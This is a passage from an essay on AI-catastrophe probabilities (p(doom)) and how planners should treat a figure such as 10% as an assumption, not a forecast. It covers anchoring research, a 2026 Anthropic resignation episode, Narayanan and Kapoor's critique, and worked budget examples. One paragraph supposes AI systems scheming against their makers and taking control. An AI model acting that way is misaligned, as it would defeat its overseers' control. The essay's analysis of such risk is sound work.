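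A report that uses a working number should show how the result changes at other values, including the value at which the decision changes. Growiec and Prettner do this well for θ but don't do it for the survival minimum. No report can vary every input, so it should also include enough of the calculation for readers to try other values.

Finally, a body should say who would be harmed if its assumption is wrong, as well as whom it hopes to protect, because both are part of the reason for its choice. A filter against weapons research that is too strict sometimes blocks a scientist with a legitimate question, as Anthropic acknowledges, while one that is too loose endangers people who may never have used the product. Under the one percent doctrine, much of the harm from a mistaken response would fall on people in other countries, who had no vote on it.

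### How a working number drifts

Even an assumption presented with all this information may soon appear without it. Drift occurs when people start treating a working number as a belief or a forecast.

The 2006 Stern Review included a 0.1% allowance for extinction in its discount rate, though it acknowledged that the figure looked high. In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, noted that if the figure was correct, a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *The Atlantic* ran the comparison under the headline "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely", and its summary line left out the "if", which turned the allowance into a statement about how people are likely to die.

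A better-documented case is RCP8.5, one of four scenarios that climate researchers developed around 2010 so that different climate models could use the same inputs. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Its developers meant it to represent a high-emissions future, near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers, policymakers and journalists were instead presenting it as "business as usual", the likely result of carrying on as before. They wrote that it would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. It leads to warming of nearly 5°C by 2100, while the policies in place at the time were expected to lead to about 3°C.

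This could happen without anyone lying. The scenarios came without probabilities, and researchers studying climate damage need some name for the world without new policies. A high scenario also makes effects easier to detect in a model, so researchers had good scientific reasons to run one often. Hausfather and Peters recommended that anyone using the high scenario call it an unlikely worst case.

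Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later in 2020 that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. They may be right, but a scenario can match fifteen years of emissions and still be a poor forecast for 2100, so their reply doesn't justify calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" for the whole century.

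### Anchors and repetition

Psychologists have studied two effects that could contribute to drift. One is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

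Anchoring is unusually easy to reproduce. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with more than 5,000 people at 36 sites. For one question, people estimated the height of Mount Everest after seeing a figure of either 2,000 or 45,500 feet. On every question, the average answers of the low-figure and high-figure groups differed by more than one standard deviation, a very large effect in psychology.

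The other effect is that repeated statements seem truer. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7, while ratings of the others barely changed. A 2010 review by Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies and found a moderate average effect, between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. The effect didn't depend on anyone giving a reason to believe the statements.

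None of these experiments tested whether people come to believe a probability of AI catastrophe because they have heard it often or used it in a budget. It seems reasonable to infer that they do, because few people have an opinion firm enough to resist an anchor, and Karger's survey showed how far graduates' estimates of extinction can move when a question is reworded. But the experiments mostly used trivia that participants had little reason to care about, and someone who has thought about AI risk for years might be harder to influence. No experiment has followed trustees who planned on a shared 10% for a year to see whether their private estimates changed.

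Published lists of p(doom) show a simpler kind of drift, where the figure stays the same but its meaning changes. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives him a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Hinton has given both figures, the first as his own impression and the second after taking other people's opinions into account. The same Axios article places his extinction figure beside a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for new readers, does warn that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

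### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching the early stages of AI model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew more than 150 million views within two days.

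Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for the company.

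Many people who read this were seeing such figures for the first time. In its article on the extinction debate, Axios suggested that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside heard a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

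Hubinger presented his figure as a belief, not a working number. He said "earnestly believe" and "I personally think", and he named both the event and the time limit. It would be a mistake to reassure people that he had only adopted 10% for planning, and the passengers' reaction is a fair response to what he said. His exact credence is less clear, since "more than 10%" fits both 11% and 60%. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but it credits Hubinger with being clear about what he meant, which it says people who talk about existential risk often aren't.

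Axios reported that many saw the post as a calculated use of fear to market Anthropic before a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had little to gain from such marketing. That is evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that Hubinger, who still worked there, was. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, proposed a test. If Anthropic was honest, the risk would have to appear in the document it files with regulators before selling shares. That is worth checking, but lawyers list many remote dangers in such documents, so a mention of extinction wouldn't show that anyone at the company puts its probability above 10%.

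The press changed the figure in small ways as it spread. The headline in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* still attributes the claim to a researcher, but presents his opinion as a measured property of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that it was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from a loss of control over AI. The percentages are close, but Hubinger's estimate covers a narrower event and only ten years, so his view is considerably more pessimistic than the comparison suggests.

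After this episode, a public body that announces it is planning on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe should expect people to take the figure as a statement of belief, like Hubinger's. If the 10% is only an assumption, the body has to say so in the same sentence.

### A label for a working number

A label won't entirely prevent drift. In 2017 Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg found that warning people about the effect of repetition reduced it but didn't remove it. Labels also get lost when someone copies the number without the surrounding paragraph. The word "planning" should therefore come before the percentage, where it is harder to cut.

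Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to spend £12 million on preparing for an AI emergency. It estimates that the programme is worth £2 million for each percentage point of risk, so the break-even probability is 6%. Its advisers' estimates run from 3% to 40%, with a median of 8%, and it has raised the figure to 10% to be cautious. It should record the increase so that no other office adds a second one for the same reason. Its label might read:

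> Our planning figure is 10%, which is an assumption for the 2027 emergency budget and not a forecast. It is the chance that, by 2057, AI causes human extinction or an equally lasting loss of human control if we don't fund the programme. Our advisers' own estimates run from 3% to 40%, with a median of 8%. We chose 10% because we would rather prepare too much than too little. The figure already includes this allowance for caution, so adding another would count it twice. At 10%, the programme is worth £20 million and costs £12 million. At 3% it is worth £6 million and we should not fund it, while at 40% it is worth £80 million. It is worth more than it costs if the chance is above 6%. If our figure is too high, taxpayers may lose money that other services needed, and if it is too low, the public will be less well protected. We will review the figure by 1 October 2027, and we ask anyone considering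 it for another decision to go back to the range first.

A minister with only ten seconds on the radio can say, "We're planning on 10%, but our advisers' estimates range from 3% to 40%."

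## How critics should answer a working number

A critic should find out whether a working number is an estimate or an assumption before choosing an objection. Suppose a minister says on the radio, "We're planning on 10%," and a caller objects that nobody has any evidence for 10%. The minister can agree, because she never said that anyone did. Her plan may have plenty of faults, but the caller hasn't identified one. The caller could have started with the earlier questions about bets, evidence and other decisions to find out whether 10% was the minister's estimate or her assumption.

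It also helps to check that both people mean the same event. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take control away from humans but not to kill everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning loss of control. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. If she attacks his 5%, she'll be arguing against something they agree on. They disagree about how bad it would be to lose control.

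### If the figure is a belief

A critic who thinks someone's credence is too high or too low should object with evidence, and some kinds of evidence are more relevant than others. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared about 9,200 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from different views of current facts.

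One of their pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for good. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who wants to lower Yampolskiy's figure should therefore argue that failures are recoverable, and not waste time on the mistakes of today's chatbots. (What people say on a podcast may not be what convinced them, so this is a guide to where to start.)

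A critic can also ask how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out, though past data is of limited use here. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers drawing a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far. The line would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, while the worry is about future systems. The low death toll is therefore weak evidence against a credence of 10%.

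### If the figure is an assumption

Take the ministry that plans on 10% when deciding whether to spend £12 million on preparing for an AI emergency. A critic could object to any of these:

1. The range: the ministry's advisers gave estimates from 3% to 40%. If it consulted only people who already worried about AI, informed opinion may extend well below 3%.
2. The practical reason: the ministry would rather prepare too much than too little. But the £12 million might otherwise pay for flood defences, where preparing too little is dangerous too.
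3. The context: 10% may be a fair premise for a budget that the ministry can revise next year, and a poor one for a thirty-year contract that it can't cancel.
4. Double counting: the ministry raised its advisers' median from 8% to 10% to be cautious. If it also exaggerated the harm for the same reason, it has allowed for caution twice.
5. Use outside the context: if another department quotes the 10% to justify licensing AI companies, a critic can object to that even if the figure was fine for the budget.

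A critic should redo the calculation, because an objection can be correct without changing the decision. The programme is worth £2 million for each percentage point of risk. If the critic removes the increase for caution, the programme is worth £16 million, which is still more than it costs. If the critic shows that the advisers' median should have been 5%, the programme is worth only £10 million and the ministry should drop it.

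### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known criticism of these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that forecasters have no good way to justify a probability of AI extinction to a sceptic.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no such records for extinction from AI. Scientists haven't seen a large asteroid hit, but they can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts they have observed. They can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so estimates depend on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran, a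 quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

A forecaster who defends her 1% estimate for AI extinction by citing a good record on elections hasn't shown that 1% is more accurate than one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states an event's true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

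This argument is convincing for very small probabilities but less so for large ones. By the formula in their footnote, exposing a forecaster who never goes below 10% takes about ten thousand times fewer forecasts under the first rule, though still more than most people will ever make.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters report the high end of their range, because the first rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. If so, some published forecasts are already partly working numbers. But they correct this in a footnote: the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range, which they think may be higher than what we'd intuitively call the forecaster's true belief. For the planner, that means reporting 15.6% instead of 10%. Since 15.6% is the right figure for a bet, the rule doesn't encourage her to exaggerate.

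Suppose the figure is only an assumption. Critics then can't object to the ministry's using 10% on the grounds that it lacks support from past cases, a theory or anyone's record, because the ministry never claimed to have derived it from them. But they can object that the range lacks this support. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask why the range stops at 3% and doesn't go down to 0.01%, at which the £12 million programme is worth £20,000. The ministry has to answer that with evidence, even if the 10% is only an assumption.

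The same doubts apply at the top of the range, though. One reader asked under the essay how Narayanan and Kapoor know that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They gave their reasons a year later in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that if a few companies control powerful AI, many products will depend on the same models and share the same weaknesses, and a single leak could defeat the whole policy of restriction. A critic can make this argument about the effects of restrictions without any view on how likely catastrophe is.

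The critics' objection about legitimacy also still applies. They don't mind if companies and other private decision makers use these forecasts, but they hold that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that says "we're only assuming it" makes its position worse, because a company whose product is banned by a new law can reasonably reject an assumption too.

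The justification a policy needs depends on what it does to people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say a measure should need stronger justification if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The ministry's emergency budget does only the first. A decree banning companies from publishing their models would do all three, and a planning figure of 10% wouldn't come close to justifying it.

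### Yudkowsky's question

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) for different reasons. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and then they started swapping p(doom) numbers instead. He objects that the number ignores what anyone does about the danger, that it works as a badge of identity, and that two people can give the same number but have completely different ideas of what would happen. He adds that most people have no training in stating probabilities, and that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it.

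Vague intuitions and differing ideas of catastrophe are good reasons to distrust a credence that someone has made up on the spot, but they matter less for a working number. A planner can multiply by 10% and leave her own intuition as vague as it is. It also matters little if three trustees who share a figure imagine different catastrophes, at least until they have to choose between grants that would help in different ones.

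Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction. If two people both say 20%, but one thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough and the other thinks normal product testing would do, they learn more from those answers than from the matching figures. One reader of the post says he got nowhere in an argument about free speech until he listed the rules he wanted for social media, and then he and his opponent quickly agreed.

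Other readers found the question hard to answer. One wanted to know whose policy it meant: a treaty between governments, a regulator's rules, or the choices of twenty people at the top of the leading labs. The same reader worried that asking for a single policy favours dramatic measures over several modest ones that would be enough together. (Someone replied, reasonably, that a set of measures can count as one policy.)

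A more serious problem is that no policy reduces the risk to zero. One reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that left a 50% chance of extinction, or 10%, or 1%. Another thought this was pedantic, since nobody expects a probability with the advice to fix a door by replacing its hinge. But anybody can check a door by opening it, and a policy to prevent extinction can't be checked so easily. A third reader compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. Any honest answer would have to state an acceptable probability of failure.

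People also need a rough probability to choose between plans. The moratorium discussed earlier comes closer to being sufficient than the package of modest safety measures at every level of risk, but the package is better if the risk is below 30%. A government that considered only what would be sufficient would choose the moratorium even at a risk of 5%.

Conditional probabilities may be the most useful figures for this purpose. One reader constantly thinks about how likely an AI takeover would be if AI systems schemed against their makers, or if a responsible company had a three-year lead, to decide which of those situations to work on. A critic can ask the minister which policy she thinks would be enough, and how likely a catastrophe would be with and without it.

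### "It's only a working number"

Suppose a campaign group writes in a leaflet, "Research shows a 10% chance that AI will end humanity." When a journalist asks to see the research, the group replies that 10% is only a working number and that nobody should take it literally. The journalist drops the question, and the group keeps printing the leaflet.

*The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was open land where people wanted to live but which was hard to defend, and the motte was the tower they retreated to when attacked. For the campaign group, the bailey is the claim about research, which brings in donations. The motte is the statement that it uses 10% for planning, which is easy to defend but would persuade hardly anyone to donate. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman,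 2011) adds that people who switch between versions of a claim may then accuse their critics of misrepresenting them. The group might tell the journalist that she had misunderstood what a planning figure is.

A critic should be suspicious if the group calls its number an assumption only after somebody objects, or if it can't name the decision the number was for or give a range. The critic should also be suspicious if the group compares its 10% with measured risks such as car accidents, because that comparison makes sense only if the 10% is an estimate. Another warning sign is that the group keeps using the figure to support whatever it is promoting, such as a petition one month and an appeal the next.

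None of this proves dishonesty, since a press officer may have copied the 10% from a budget and written "research shows" out of habit. The critic should therefore ask what the group's own estimate is and whether it will correct the leaflet, which an honest group can easily answer. A group that was using 10% only for planning can give its range and change the wording to "we assume". If it says that its own estimate is also 10%, the figure is a belief, and the journalist can argue with it about the evidence. If it won't give an estimate or change the leaflet, it still wants readers to believe the stronger claim.

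Critics can also misuse the motte-and-bailey accusation. *The motte and bailey fallacy*, a discussion on a philosophy forum, quotes Randy Harris's reply that Shackel is just as guilty of avoiding a real fight. If the ministry called its 10% an assumption from the first day, a critic who accuses it of retreating is avoiding a discussion of the budget. Critics can settle this by looking at what the ministry published before anyone objected.

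### People who plan on zero

Many people who dismiss AI catastrophe think its probability is above zero but leave it out of their plans, which has the same effect as treating it as zero. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that existential risk from AI was "a distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine, and that we should "take the plunge".

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" conveniently implies both that the risk isn't zero and that nobody need worry about it. Cowen hadn't checked whether any particular number would justify both claims. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude from this that they were safe.

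Alexander is right that being uncertain doesn't make zero a sensible estimate, but he goes too far when he adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. AI might kill everyone, leave people poorer or leave them richer. Someone who knew nothing about these outcomes couldn't give each of them 50%, because only one can happen and the total would be 150%. It would be better to give a range.

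Zero can still be a sensible working number, by the same standard as 10%. Suppose a sceptical official's real range is 0.1% to 2%. The £12 million emergency programme is worth at most £4 million to him, so he can plan on zero and reject it without further calculation. Now suppose somebody proposes an emergency phone line between AI companies and the government, which costs £500,000 and is worth £1 million for each percentage point of risk. It breaks even at 0.5%, which is inside his range, and at 2% it is worth four times its cost. If he turns it down because he plans on zero, his decision depends on that assumption, and a critic can fairly ask him to argue that the risk is below 0.5%.

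Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice has a similar weakness. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Any policy whose only benefit is preventing AI catastrophe fails that test, however little it costs and however large the risk turns out to be. A reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

*AI as Normal Technology* does better. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they assume AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. Many of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help even if that assumption is wrong. They also favour competition and open model releases, but admit that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say governments should pursue these policies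 cautiously and be readier to change course if AI develops differently.

So they give their assumption, their reason for it and the harm it might do, which is more than most people who plan on 10% do. But they don't say what evidence would make them change course. In their 2026 essay, they ask people who favour restrictions how far they would go, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries. They expect anyone who can't answer to keep demanding more restrictions. It would be fair to ask them in return what an AI would have to do before they stopped recommending open releases.

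### A funder and a critic

A foundation is considering a $20 million programme to test AI systems independently. Its health grants save one life per $5,000, so spending the $20 million on them would save 4,000 lives. The proposal uses a working probability of 10% for AI catastrophe by 2056 and assumes that the tests would remove 1/100,000 of that risk. It counts a permanent loss of human control as being as bad as everyone dying. With 8 billion people alive today, the programme would save 0.1 × 8 billion ÷ 100,000, or 8,000 lives on average. A critic who prefers the health grants asks to meet the foundation.

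She first asks the programme officer whether 10% is the foundation's own estimate. He says it isn't, and shows her the minutes of a board meeting in January. Five advisers had given 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the board chose the middle figure so that it could compare all its AI proposals on the same basis. She had planned to object that nobody has evidence for exactly 10%, but she drops the objection.

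She works out the break-even probability. Each percentage point of risk adds 800 lives to the programme's expected benefit, so the programme beats the health grants if the risk is above 5%. The advisers' range includes 5%, so the choice of figure affects which option comes out ahead.

She then asks who the advisers are and learns that all five work on AI safety. This is a good objection because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people who join that field tend to be worried already, and their colleagues reinforce the worry. She proposes adding the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The officer could quibble that the superforecasters were asked only about extinction, but he accepts the addition.

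They can use the average because the value of the programme rises in proportion to the risk. The five original figures average 15.6%, and adding the sixth lowers the average to about 13%. If the superforecasters' figure gets half the weight and the advisers share the rest, the average is 8%. The critic mentions that *Dissolving AI Risk* finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. The officer replies that the average can still be well above 5%, as it was in their own calculation. To get below 5%, she would have to give the superforecasters about 70% of the weight.

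The critic next checks for double counting. Nobody raised the 10% for caution or added future generations to the 8 billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor warn that counting every life that might ever exist can make the tiniest risk outweigh everything else.) But the officer admits that "one part in 100,000" is a guess. If the true effect is half as large, the programme breaks even at a probability of 10% instead of 5%. If it is a tenth as large, the programme breaks even at 50%. The critic says the foundation should pay for one year of testing and look at the results before it commits the rest of the money. The officer agrees to put that to the board.

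Finally, the critic asks where else the foundation uses the figure. The foundation uses it to compare AI proposals but doesn't mention it in appeals to donors. The foundation keeps the 10%, adds 0.38% to its published range, and prints the 5% threshold beside that range. The critic still thinks the superforecasters deserve more than 70% of the weight, and she can now argue for that knowing it would change the decision.

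The next week she visits another foundation, which has the same proposal, the same 10% and the same sum. This officer also calls the 10% a working number, but he has no minutes. His five advisers gave 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, and he says he went above them all because extinction would be so terrible. But his sum already accounts for that by counting 8 billion lives. At the advisers' average of 4%, the testing programme would save 3,200 lives, 800 fewer than the health grants.

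The officer objects that the critic can't call an assumption false. She replies that she is calling it a bad assumption, and quotes the line "our analysis finds a 10% chance of catastrophe" from the foundation's annual report. She asks him for his own estimate and whether he will correct the report. He puts the chance at about 4% and agrees to make the correction. The foundation can no longer use the 10%, and at 4% the grant is worth making only if the officer can show that the tests would remove more than one part in 80,000 of the risk.
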